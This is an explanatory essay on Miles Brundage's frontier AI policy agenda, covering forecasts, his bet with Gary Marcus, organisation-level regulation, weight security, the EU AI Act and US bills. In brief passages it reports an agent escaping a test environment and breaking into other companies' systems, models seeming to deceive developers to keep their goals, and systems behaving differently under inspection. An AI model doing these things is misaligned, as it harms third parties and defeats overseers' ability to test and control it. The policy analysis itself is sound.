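# Miles Brundage's policy agenda for frontier AI after leaving OpenAI

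## The 2024 departure essay and its claims about AI progress, jobs and benefits

Miles Brundage is an AI policy researcher who left OpenAI in October 2024, after six years, to work on policy from outside the industry. He joined as a research scientist on the policy team, later headed policy research, and finally advised OpenAI's executives and board as Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive work. His teams started OpenAI's external red teaming programme, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave, and led the work on its first system cards, which describe a model's risks and how the company tested for them. Before joining OpenAI, he earned a doctorate at Arizona State University, did postdoctoral work at Oxford and worked at the US Department of Energy.

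In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage gave three reasons for leaving and found it hard to say which mattered most. First, he had no time for research he thought important, and OpenAI's review of what its staff publish had become too restrictive, although he considered some review reasonable and had helped write the rules. Second, he wanted to be, and appear, less biased, since people have good reason to question policy ideas from a company with money at stake. Third, he had already told the executives and the board a fair amount of what he thought OpenAI needed to do.

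Drawing on that last job, Brundage concluded that neither the world nor any frontier lab, meaning a company that builds the most capable AI systems of the day, was ready for AGI. He included OpenAI in this. He dislikes the word AGI because it suggests a single threshold, so he defined readiness as being able to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable AI safely, securely and beneficially. He also distinguished being ready now from being on track to be ready when it counts, since a company that is unprepared today for systems that do not exist yet can still be prepared by the time they do. He did not say whether the labs and the world were on track, which he thought depended on safety culture, how regulation changes companies' incentives and how hard safety turns out to be. His claim is therefore milder than it first sounds, and he doubted that OpenAI's leaders would dispute it. But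 he judged the remaining gaps large enough to occupy him for the rest of his career.

The essay named six research topics:

- Assessment and forecasting of AI progress: measuring what AI systems can do and projecting the trend.
- Regulation of frontier AI safety and security: giving companies reasons to control catastrophic risks, and ways to prove that they do.
- Economic impacts: lost jobs, taxes, and what people do if they no longer have to work.
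- Beneficial applications: spreading useful AI faster and more widely than markets would.
- Compute governance: policy that acts on AI through the chips and datacentres it needs.
- "AI grand strategy": the overall plan by which AI is supposed to benefit all of humanity.

He expected to narrow the list to one or two after a few months of exploring.

### Why he changed his mind about forecasting

A few years earlier, Brundage had argued to effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, that forecasting was not necessarily the best use of their time. Many of them cared a great deal about when particular AI capabilities would arrive, but he argued that many of the right policies do not depend on the date. A government that needs staff who understand AI, for example, needs them whether a given system is three years away or ten.

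Brundage did not retract that argument in 2024, but he had come to think it overlooked how policymakers behave. Most will not act until a situation looks urgent to them, and if it really is urgent, somebody has to explain credibly why. He pointed to the many warnings about pandemic preparedness before COVID. On this view, a forecast can help persuade a government to adopt a policy but does little to help it decide which one.

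A forecast of AI progress has to persuade people who suspect hype, which is partly why Brundage wanted to make such claims from outside a company. He called for quantitative tests of AI capabilities, extrapolations from them, and analysis of what particular policies would do. He accepted that he would lose access to some unpublished work, but thought public information was enough because the labs' internal systems were not far ahead of the ones they sold.

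That assumption has held up poorly. In October 2026 OpenAI released a broad set of new mathematical results from an internal model. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, Gary Marcus (2026), a scientist and well-known sceptic of generative AI, complained that the company had disclosed nothing about the model's architecture, training or failure rate. He could not tell whether the system was a step toward AGI or a clever method that works only where a computer can check the answer. An independent forecaster in Brundage's position has the same difficulty.

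Brundage tried to convey urgency in *Time's Up for AI Policy*, published in December 2024 on the day OpenAI announced o3, a model built for long chains of reasoning. He wrote that AI that beats people in nearly every cognitive domain was "almost certain to be built and deployed in the next few years". He based this on how language models are trained. A model first learns to predict text from the internet, then improves through feedback on real tasks. With enough trial and error, he argued, it can outperform people at any well-defined task. He expected companies to scale up that trial and error, combine it with agents that operate computers, build much larger datacentres and automate more of AI research, none of which needed a new paradigm. He admitted that he had no airtight argument. Much of his case depends on tasks being well-defined, and much professional work has no agreed test of success.

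Based on this forecast, Brundage argued that the United States needed comprehensive AI regulation and dramatically more technical capacity in government by the end of 2025, if not earlier. By then, he wrote, companies also needed a far better safety culture, and countries needed to make progress on rules for military AI. The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law at the end of 2025.

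Missed dates are a particular problem for Brundage because his strategy depends on people believing him about urgency. He also predicted that AI capabilities able to cause a very serious incident, with billions in damage or hundreds of deaths, would arrive during 2025. In *2025 in AI predictions*, part of a yearly scoring of public forecasts, Taylor marked this one "likely false" because there was no strong indication that it had come true. The forecast was about capabilities rather than an actual disaster, so a year without a disaster does not refute it, but this also makes it hard to check.

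### The bet with Gary Marcus

A bet between Marcus and Brundage is easier to check. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published on 30 December 2024, sets out the terms. If AI systems can perform at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage picks. If they can perform fewer than eight, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus picks. Each man has promised to donate his sum whoever wins, so the stake is control over where the money goes.

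Brundage stands to direct $2,000 of Marcus's money if he wins and to lose control of $20,000 of his own if he loses. The bet therefore favours him only if his chance of winning is above 10/11, or about 91%, which gives some indication of his confidence. In January 2025, 54 people gave him a 17% chance on *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus. Marcus and Brundage warn readers not to infer Marcus's own probability from the odds.

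The tasks come from lists that Marcus had proposed earlier, excluding any that need a robot. Ordinary adults could do four of them: follow a new film, follow a new novel, write a newspaper-quality obituary without inventing facts, and learn almost any new video game within hours. Two take professional skill: writing a persuasive legal brief with no made-up cases, and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language request. The other four are at the limits of human ability: writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, making Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries, and converting arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can verify.

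Brundage can still win if AI fails two of the tasks. Even if it manages all the everyday and professional tasks and the proofs, he still needs it to succeed at one of the books, the screenplays or the discoveries, and the terms require "little or no human involvement" for each of those.

The rules are otherwise generous to him. Both men must agree on the judges, who are to assess what is technically feasible at a modest cost per task. The suggested scale is a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. Nobody needs to have done the task by the deadline. Some tailoring is allowed, but ten wholly separate systems would not count. For the proofs, a clarification suggests a test on 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, with success required on all 20.

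Marcus was comfortably ahead after one year. He had predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. Taylor scored this prediction as correct but allowed that AI could perhaps pass the reading task. In *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*, Marcus said the number of tasks solved might be zero and ruled out AGI in 2026 and 2027.

On 20 November 2026, Aaronson (2026) reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the mathematician Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a stronger form of an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17.4 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Models that can write formal mathematics on this scale have much of the skill needed for the proof-conversion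 task, though the bet requires them to convert other people's papers without a single failure.

It is less clear whether the result helps Brundage with the discovery task. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called it "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that AI had done it alone. Alpöge guided the models over months, and Marcus argues that AGI would not have needed his guidance. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) is far more enthusiastic about the same weeks, but it also says that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. The disagreement has shifted from whether AI could produce results of this quality to how much of the work was the AI's, which the terms leave to the judges.

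Brundage's bet has a year left to run. The January 2025 estimate that he had a 17% chance of winning now looks too low, but at the odds he accepted, he needs a 91% chance to break even. A strict reading of "little or no human involvement" could also rule out the discovery task, and he would then need AI to write a prize-worthy book or screenplay to win.

One forecast on Taylor's list shows why such scores need careful reading. A forecaster gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous open questions in mathematics, during 2025. Taylor correctly marked the forecast false. Less than eleven months after the deadline, another company's models solved one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis. An error of that size matters to someone betting on the date, but much less to a legislature that needs several years to pass a law.

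### Fast progress and slow effects

Marcus doubts how capable AI will become, while Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question what would follow if it became highly capable. Their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, also counts electricity and the internet as "normal", so the term is not meant to belittle AI. They reject treating AI as something like a separate species, autonomous and potentially superintelligent, and expected its transformative economic and social effects to take decades.

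Brundage also compares AI to electricity, but he differs in allowing the comparison to a new species. Two months earlier, in *Some Very Important Things (That I Won't Be Working On This Year)*, he had complained that even some people at frontier companies think they are building cool products, when the better analogy is electricity "or even a new, smarter species".

By November 2026 the normal-technology position had a new statement and a nonprofit behind it. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced the nonprofit, STABL, and sorted people by whether they take seriously AI's transformative potential and the bottlenecks between a capability and its effects. Kapoor and his colleagues say that many AI chief executives take the potential seriously but ignore the bottlenecks, while defenders of existing professions and rules see the bottlenecks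 well and want to keep them. STABL aims to take both seriously. In their example from medicine, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years, and the useful question is whether regulators could make testing faster.

The three expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, so they no longer offer much comfort to anyone who hopes AI will stall. They do see a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. When they had frontier AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. This is the best evidence against Brundage's inference from well-defined tasks to nearly every cognitive domain, although the three qualify their finding with "yet" and plan to repeat the test with better models.

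Their view threatens less of Brundage's agenda than one might expect. Both sides want institutions to improve, although Brundage, who saw little time to set up new ones, asks mainly for more money and staff at existing agencies. He also thinks that scarce resources and poor understanding of AI keep its benefits from spreading. If organisations adopt AI slowly, governments have longer to prepare for job losses. But slow adoption gives little protection against an attacker, who needs only a capable model and does not have to reorganise a large institution before using it.

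Brundage put security at the top of the list, arguing that nobody can govern AI without controlling where the model weights go. The weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, so whoever copies them has the model. Kapoor and colleagues, by contrast, expect highly capable models to stay widely available, so they want society to become resilient to them. A government could do both, but one that believed Kapoor and colleagues' forecast would spend less on guarding weights than Brundage would like.

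### Early retirement, taxes and lost jobs

Brundage is more hopeful about AI's economic effects than most people who write about AI risk. He thought it likely that within years, not decades, AI could bring enough growth for everyone to retire early at a high standard of living, provided that governments distribute the gains fairly. He wants this to happen, and he considers removing the obligation to work for a living one of the strongest arguments for building AI.

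Brundage worries about reaching a world of plenty carelessly. He compares the bad outcome to *WALL-E*, the animated film in which machines do everything and people live in comfortable idleness. Some people would keep working, but perhaps with less reason to, and a civilisation in which few people have reason to attempt anything could stagnate. He offers no remedy, but complains that political and cultural preparation for this has not begun.

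Brundage mostly asks questions about taxes, too. He wants to know what the "robot tax" that some people have proposed would do, and how it would compare with a tax on compute (the processing power that AI runs on) or a value-added tax on AI. A robot tax is usually a charge on firms that replace workers with machines, but it is hard to decide whether a machine has replaced a worker if the firm never hired one. Compute is easier to measure, but a tax on it would apply to medical research as well as spam. An AI value-added tax would apply to the value that AI adds to a product, which accountants would have to separate from the rest of the price. Brundage also raises the possibility of having no special AI tax. Ordinary taxes may instead become more urgent if the returns to owning capital far outpace the returns to labour.

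Before any of that, Brundage expected trouble, starting with work that people can do remotely. In February 2025 he was "quite confident" that AI would eliminate many millions of jobs in the next few years, and he was very concerned about call-centre workers in developing countries in particular. He knew that others expected displaced workers to find new jobs quickly, but he put off discussing that argument.

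The prediction is hard to check because it is about jobs eliminated, not people out of work. Millions of jobs could disappear with little change in unemployment if the people who lose them soon find others. Some 2025 forecasts are easier to check. On Taylor's list, Guive Assadi gives a less than 30% chance that US unemployment will stay above 10% for any six-month period in the following five years. Taylor marked as false a much bolder forecast that an AI agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs after six more months of improvement.

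Brundage's prediction is still open because the "next few years" it covers have not passed. In *The AI Labor Debate*, Tawil (2026) argues that governments need not wait for the outcome, because the case for starting to act holds whether AI hollows out jobs, reshapes them gradually, creates new ones or does all three at once. Brundage once made much the same argument about forecasting to the effective altruists. Tawil's argument faces the difficulty that changed Brundage's mind, which is that governments seldom act on a problem they cannot yet see.

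### Who gets the benefits

Brundage thinks too few of AI's benefits arrive without government help, though he does not deny that many do. He also thinks people in the industry can see how far the spread of useful AI falls short of what is possible. He considers the "AI for good" field well-meaning but inefficient. In his view, civil society and governments lack technical expertise, and nobody has a good theory of what needs doing.

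Companies will build some useful things because customers pay for them, so the theory he wants would first identify the problems that markets won't solve and direct public money there. The next step would be to choose between building a narrow system for one problem and improving general systems that would handle it along with others. Subsidizing existing technology may also do more good than inventing something new. Kapoor and colleagues' example of clinical trials suggests a further case, in which the market and the technology both exist but the approval process causes the delay.

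Brundage also expected the gap between free and paid AI to widen. For a short time in 2024, free users had access to OpenAI's best paid model, GPT-4o, with usage limits. He thought that period was already over, because companies had learned to get better answers by using more computing power on each question, and customers who pay more can have more of it. He does not object to every such difference, but he wants people to decide how large the gap should be before they drift into a world of "cognitive haves and have-nots".

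Brundage gives two reasons why even someone who cares only about preventing catastrophe should pay attention to AI's benefits. First, if rival companies or countries come to see that they share an interest in those benefits, they may be less inclined to cut corners on safety to beat each other. Second, some applications make society more resilient, so that it can withstand more capable AI, or more abuse of it, before serious harm results. The second argument is stronger, and it is close to what Kapoor and his colleagues now put at the centre of their own programme. The first depends on rivals responding to common gains with restraint. They might just as well race harder for a larger share, and Brundage gives no example to settle the question.

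In February 2025, four months after the essay, Brundage shortened the list. He named five subjects that he considered very important but would not focus on that year, because he thought his skills suited other problems better. They included the economic impacts of AI, rules and infrastructure for AI agents, and the search for a US–European deal over the EU's AI Act.

He also gave up work on AI literacy, by which he means people's practical grasp of what AI can and cannot do. He thought companies had explained their products poorly, so people relied on AI too much in some places and too little in others, and even highly educated users believed made-up answers. To his knowledge, no company had published evidence that its interface design helped people judge when to trust the output.

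The last subject Brundage listed as one to leave to others was helping the public and officials to "feel the AGI", meaning to grasp how fast AI is moving. The choice is odd because this was the reason he had come round to forecasting, and he wrote in the same post that it might be the biggest bottleneck of all. He suggested demonstrations, documentaries and well-informed science fiction, and hoped others would make them. He increasingly spent his own time on the rules for frontier companies and on checking whether the companies follow them.

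## Rules for AI companies: standards, incentives and evidence

Brundage gives two reasons why AI companies cut corners on safety. A company bears only part of the harm if its model causes a disaster, so it has less reason to prevent one than society does. It also cannot check how careful its rivals are, so it may assume that they are cutting corners, or soon will, and do the same to keep up. In his departure essay, Brundage accepted that commercial incentives encourage some kinds of safety, but he did not trust them to handle risks that are new, ambiguous or spread across many people, or disasters that are improbable but enormous.

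Regulation can bring a company's interests closer to society's, for instance by penalizing carelessness. Distrust between rivals is harder to remove, because a company has to prove that it is careful without exposing trade secrets or details that would help someone misuse its models. Brundage compares this to arms control, where states struggle to show they are complying without revealing sensitive information. In 2024 he expected dozens of companies to have systems capable of causing a catastrophe within a few years at most. He therefore looked first to existing government powers and to the EU's AI Act, which was already law but still needed detailed rules for general-purpose models.

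### Judging the company as well as the product

Most work on AI safety concerns particular systems. A system is a model plus its filters, its tools and the limits on what each account can do. In May 2025, in *Why We Need to Think Bigger in AI Policy (Literally)*, Brundage argued for more attention to the company behind the system, which he calls organisation-level governance. He wanted people to ask less often whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet is safe and more often whether Anthropic will cause a catastrophe.

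Until then, the best argument that a system was safe was often that it wasn't capable enough to do serious harm. Brundage expected that argument to fail soon. Safety would then depend on safeguards, which a thief who copied the model could remove. Testing the model can't show how easily a thief could get in, because that depends on company practices such as how quickly it patches its software and whether staff can open work accounts on personal phones.

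Misuse is also hard to judge from a system's output alone. A company might notice many requests to find security flaws in an open-source program. They may come from the program's maintainers, who want to fix the flaws, or from a government agency that wants to exploit them. To tell the difference, the company needs staff who investigate accounts. These staff also sometimes ask a government whether to shut down a network of fraudsters or keep watching it.

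Company policies also change more slowly than products. By Brundage's count, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each publicly updated their safety policies at most four times, while each had launched more systems than that and altered many of them repeatedly. Outside assessors are scarce, so he wants them to spend more time checking whether a company follows its own policy, because a convincing finding that it does applies to all its systems. But a company can follow a bad policy, so his approach also needs an outside standard for what a good one contains.

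Outsiders who get involved only shortly before a launch may never see a system that the company doesn't release. A company might use its best model only for its own research, or to train the smaller models that customers get. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent running partly on an unreleased prototype escaped a test environment and broke into other companies' systems, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

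The hardest case is what Brundage calls "the Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker that designed its vehicles to behave differently during emissions tests. An inspector may be looking at the wrong system, in which case more thorough testing doesn't help. The inspector has to ask about the people involved, such as whether managers pressed engineers to meet an unrealistic schedule. Brundage thinks it is often reasonable to believe companies about which system they are showing, but he worries about cases where the stakes are high and the parties distrust each other, including any future treaty on AI.

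His last argument is that the line between one AI system and another is no longer clear. When OpenAI announced its o3 model, it published different results for the same underlying model using different amounts of computing power. It then released o3 first inside Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports. Deep Research has a system card, but OpenAI can keep changing the product. Brundage imagines a future "Deep Research Max" that uses far more computing power, and thinks it would be arbitrary to call it either the same system or a new one. A company is easier to identify because it has a legal identity and a mailing address.

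Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a legal scholar, developed the legal side of this idea two months later in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They ask what should make a developer subject to a law. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, set a threshold of 10^26 operations for the computing power used to train a model. That same month OpenAI released o1 and the smaller o1-mini, which gain much of their ability from reasoning at length before they answer. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini almost certainly fell below the threshold, although it beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. A law that applied only to models with dangerous properties would be worse, because it would give developers a reason not to look for those properties.

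Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead cover any company that spends more than a certain amount on AI research, for example $1 billion a year. They liken a frontier AI company to a bank because it keeps changing and running its models after release. A bank's products can become risky overnight if its internal processes fail, so regulators supervise the bank itself. Regulators can approve drugs one by one because a drug that has left the factory is not normally made more dangerous by what its maker does later.

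### What company-level rules could miss

The most obvious gap in a spending threshold is that it will leave out small developers if dangerous capabilities spread to companies well behind the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer, though they think the leading companies would still need special rules. The gap matters more for Brundage, who expected dozens of companies to reach dangerous capabilities soon. Ball and Ramakrishnan are less worried that a large company would split itself up to stay under the threshold, since courts and regulators already know how to treat related firms as one.

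A careful company can also build a dangerous model by mistake. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention early experiments in which models seemed to deceive their developers in order to keep their original goals. In that situation, an inspector who studied only the company could find honest staff and accurate records and miss the danger, so someone still has to test the model.

Brundage accepts that assessors must sometimes examine individual systems, at least to check whether a company follows its policy. He proposes "organizational safety cases", which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a whole organisation is safe enough. Each would include the safety cases for the organisation's individual systems. It would also cover how the organisation uses its computing power, how well its security performs in independent tests, and why serious violations would probably be discovered. He would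 then ask how much of the world's computing power belongs to organisations with a strong case, and how much risk comes from the rest.

### Guarding the weights

In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* (March 2025), Brundage concedes much of the argument against putting so much weight on security, which is that no company can keep out a determined government, or that trying would slow research too much to be worthwhile. Attackers need only one way in, and some have enormous budgets. No leading company is more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor, so none can accept a security measure that halves the speed of its research.

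Brundage therefore gives up on protecting most algorithmic secrets, which an employee can memorise and pass on in a sentence or two. He thinks companies can protect model weights because the files are so large. A trillion-parameter model takes up a few terabytes, and writing down its parameters at one per second would take about 32,000 years (Brundage's figure of hundreds of thousands is too high). Computers copy much faster, but engineers can limit what leaves a datacentre. Almost everyone who uses a model, including most of the company's own researchers, needs only its answers, not a copy of the weights.

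In his picture of success, nobody can move the weights without approval from several people. Equipment at both ends of each cable lets through only certain kinds of data, perhaps with a daily cap, and armed guards protect the building. One technology this requires, confidential computing, which protects data even while a chip is working on it, did not yet scale to the largest models when he wrote. He wants governments and philanthropists to help pay for it, and for open-source designs that companies could share, so that no company bears the whole cost.

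A rival can also train its own model on the answers of a better one, a method called distillation, without stealing any weights. Brundage replies that the resulting copies may fall short of the original, and that some attackers will still want the original. That is enough to justify developing the technology, but it doesn't settle how many models are worth the effort of protecting. He does not want to keep every model's weights secret, and he sees benefits in releasing some openly.

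### The three-part framework

In *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, published in June 2025, Brundage divided frontier AI governance into the three parts named in the title. For security, standards define how much is enough, incentives give a company a reason to pay for strong security despite the expense, and evidence helps it convince others that it has done the work.

Brundage uses "standards" to mean a detailed, mutually agreed account of what counts as safe and secure enough for the most capable systems. Limits on contaminants in food are a familiar example of a standard. AI standards need not be formal technical documents, which are often paywalled and which few people read. He lists the EU's Code of Practice and the best practices of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, as possible sources. He is also open to a market in which private regulators compete. He wants experts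 to update the standards regularly, whoever writes them.

His preferred incentive is a US federal law that fines companies for breaking specific safety and security standards and also encourages them to report mistakes honestly. He prefers this to a patchwork of state laws, or to leaving the EU to make rules for American companies. He also wants private pressure, such as lower insurance premiums for companies that meet a higher bar. Other options on his list include:

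- purchasing requirements set by governments and companies
- checks by investors before they make large investments or loans
- consumer choices informed by independent scorecards
- conditions on importing restricted goods such as advanced chips

Brundage wants several of these measures at once, partly because an industry that captures one regulator would still face the other measures, and partly because some companies fear lawsuits more than insurance premiums. Insurance may be a weak instrument because insurers usually set prices from past losses, and AI catastrophes have caused almost none so far. Brundage himself doubts that cyber insurance has been a great success.

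Evidence can come from a company's own disclosures, outside assessors or whistleblowers. Assessors might only test the public product, or they might also read internal documents and inspect training data. If whistleblowers are protected, the absence of reports is also some evidence of compliance, because staff could have safely reported violations. Brundage notes that the financial sector has had success paying whistleblowers, and thinks the same approach could work in AI.

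The framework works only if the standards are good. A government cannot fine a company under a rule so vague that no one can tell whether the company broke it, and nobody yet knows exactly what makes a frontier model "safe enough". If the companies must agree to the standards, they may accept only those that require what they already do.

### The EU AI Act as an example

Brundage applies the framework to the EU AI Act. The Act supplies the incentive through penalties tied to a company's income. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, supplies the standards. The evidence part was still unsettled in June 2025, when people disagreed about the role of outside assessors.

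Thirteen scientists led the drafting of the EU's AI code of practice, and more than 1,000 people took part over eleven months, according to interface's *From Code to Compliance*. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, according to Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025). Most providers have duties on transparency and copyright, and those whose models pose a "systemic risk" have extra duties. These extra duties depend on a company's models, as in SB 1047, but in the code's first draft they included a document governing all of the company's development practices. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this kind of mixture of model-based and company-wide rules a sensible intermediate step.

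Brundage and Ball had commented on that first draft in November 2024, in *On the EU AI Code of Practice*. They supported the draft's transparency rules but found some too vague to follow. A company could have satisfied one passage on training data with a few paragraphs or with hundreds of pages. They wanted companies to tell the public what goals and values they build into their models, and wanted the EU's AI Office to publish how often and why it lets companies withhold information.

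Brundage and Ball thought the list of systemic risks was much too long. Nobody can measure a model's effect on "society as a whole" before its release, so they proposed to keep only risks that developers can test for in advance: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, and manipulation. They would measure each risk by how much a new model adds to what existing models can already do. This keeps the burden reasonable, but if one careless company releases a dangerous model, every later model of similar ability adds little risk by comparison.

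The two also wanted to drop the separate safety reports and have companies update their main safety document instead. They asked for specific protection for employees who report violations to the government, and for revisions of the Code, perhaps every year. Brundage commented again in January 2025, this time on the second draft. He thought its most demanding requirements were mostly feasible for big companies, but added that this did not mean all was well.

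### Ball's private certifiers

Ball would give private bodies a larger role. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that the government license and oversee several competing organisations, each with its own standards and methods of checking that developers meet them. Developers could choose whether to join one. If the organisation certified that a developer met a heightened standard of care, people harmed by a customer's misuse of the developer's models could no longer sue the developer for compensation under tort law.

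In Brundage's terms, the certifier provides both the standards and the evidence, and protection from lawsuits is the incentive. He found much to like in the plan and thought it might have a chance in the political climate of 2025. *Dialogue with Dean Ball on his Private Governance Proposal* introduces a shared document in which he and Ball exchanged comments. They reached no conclusion, and Brundage was not sure he still agreed with everything he had written there.

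Certifiers that compete for developers' business may do so by being lenient. Ball's plan includes safeguards against this, which government oversight is meant to enforce. The plan also removes one of the pressures that Brundage wants to keep, since a certified company has less to fear from the courts. The idea still has some support. Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow, welcomed the FRONTIER Act, a 2026 federal bill, and in a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Fathom's chief executive called for "a competitive market of independent verifiers".

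### What Brundage put first in 2026

By 2026 the United States had missed Brundage's end-of-2025 deadline for comprehensive regulation, and he lowered his aims. In *We're in Triage Mode for AI Policy*, he hoped at best to remove 80% of the risk with 20% of the effort that a slower pace of progress would have allowed. He wanted policymakers to focus on avoiding the worst outcomes, such as an engineered pandemic that kills billions, an AI takeover or a permanent global dictatorship. He expected the world to fail to prevent some lesser disasters, a category in which he included terrorist attacks that kill thousands or even millions.

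Brundage thought 2025 had been largely wasted. Governments cut public health programmes when they could have paid for vaccines in advance and for far-UVC lamps, which disinfect indoor air. Nobody began a serious effort to fix flaws in widely used open-source software before attackers with AI could find them. Safety research remained small and underfunded, and there were too few qualified auditors to check every company that might become dangerous. He therefore wanted to concentrate on a few dozen companies at most and on a narrow set of risks. He agreed that the 70th most capable company might soon be dangerous too, but he was not confident that even the seventh most capable would be ready.

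Brundage was most critical of two new state laws on frontier developers' safety policies, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. He thought industry lobbying had badly weakened both. SB 53 required a company to publish a policy "even if it's garbage", and the RAISE Act would add only a requirement that the policy be detailed. Neither law required anyone outside the company to check whether it followed the policy. He liked the EU's rules better but feared that American pressure would stop the EU from enforcing them.

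Brundage asked policymakers for state laws that build on SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and for a federal compromise that could pass before the November 2026 elections. He knew that many insiders had given up on Congress for the year, but thought their pessimism was partly self-fulfilling.

### State laws and the federal bills

The state laws do somewhat more than Brundage's summary suggests. *New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 article in The Paypers, lists whistleblower protections and incident reports among SB 53's requirements, and whistleblowers are one of his sources of evidence. He is right about the quality of the policies, though. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes an emerging consensus that companies should adopt and publish safety frameworks, but a company can do both even if its framework isn't good.

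Congress did not pass the compromise Brundage wanted. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) compares three serious proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that would evaluate advanced models and could block dangerous ones.

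| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | Published safety policy, whistleblower protection, incident reports within 15 days |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Detailed published policy, incident reports within 72 hours, fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Introduced in July 2026, since revised | Evaluations and power to block models, but no binding federal safety standards |
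| MONITOR Act (federal) | Introduced | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (federal) | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for models' unintended actions against third parties |

The FRONTIER Act would let a regulator block a model, which goes further than the fines Brundage asked for. But the regulator would have this power without binding safety standards, so developers would know less about what they had to do to avoid being blocked. The MONITOR Act is closer to the drug-style approval that Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a poor fit for AI. The SAFE AI Act comes nearest to Brundage's interest in companies as a whole, because evaluators inside a company could see models that it never releases. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

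None of the three would override stronger state laws, a recent change that Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable political shift. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a longer draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Brundage would have mixed feelings about the change. It preserves the patchwork of state rules that he hoped a federal law would replace, but it also prevents a weak federal law from canceling a strong state one.

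Companies are still trying to shape the result. In October 2026, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder.

### The case for building capacity first

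Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock think governments should hold off on substantive rules and prepare to write good ones. In *Radical Optionality* (2026), they start from the possibility that AI will change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, perhaps within ten years. They doubt anyone can predict how, and governments have a poor record of regulating technologies they do not yet understand. In 1992, for example, Congress passed a law on home audio recording that the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete. Bad rules are also hard to remove.

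They also reject leaving AI to the market. A technology with major military uses will need some regulation eventually, and a government that has not prepared may act in a panic. Hiring experts and setting up secure ways to test models take years, so governments have to start before the dangers are obvious. Winter and Bullock recommend reporting requirements, whistleblower protection, government testing of models before release, legal definitions that officials can update quickly, and voluntary standards for protecting model weights.

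Brundage supports most of that list. He disagrees with them about binding standards, which he wants now and they would delay, mainly because his forecasts imply that a government that spends the next few years preparing may be ready too late. But the short timeline is also a problem for his own plan, because inexperienced officials would have to write and enforce the standards. He proposes revising the rules often, which helps only if legislators allow it.

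Winter and Bullock would spend almost without limit on preparation. They argue that a measure would be worth many times its cost even if it had a 95% chance of achieving nothing. This argument doesn't help a government decide what to do first, and money cannot quickly produce experienced staff. They also argue that their programme is more politically realistic than strict regulation. That was easier to defend in April 2026 than in December, when Congress was considering, but had not passed, a bill that would require government approval for advanced models.

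The two accept that preparation will stop being enough if transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers are appearing, but they give no test for recognising that moment. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups thought that moment had arrived by September. They told Senate leaders that binding safety standards set by the government were needed because of the summer's incidents with AI agents and several whistleblowers' accounts.

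## Independent audits of AI companies

In his departure essay, Brundage asked how an AI company could prove that it is careful without revealing trade secrets or helping people misuse its models. His answer is to show the evidence to qualified outsiders, who keep it confidential and publish their conclusions. Financial auditors already work this way. They examine a company's internal accounts, which investors don't see, and publish an opinion on them.

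In 2025 Brundage co-founded a nonprofit, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), to develop the idea of independent auditing. It launched in January 2026 alongside *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), a long paper whose 48 authors include Ball, Ramakrishnan and Bommasani. The paper argues that companies can't earn trust through publication alone, because some important details should stay confidential and need an expert to interpret them. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage wrote that people can support auditing even if they regard AI as a normal technology, since independent safety testing also developed for electricity.

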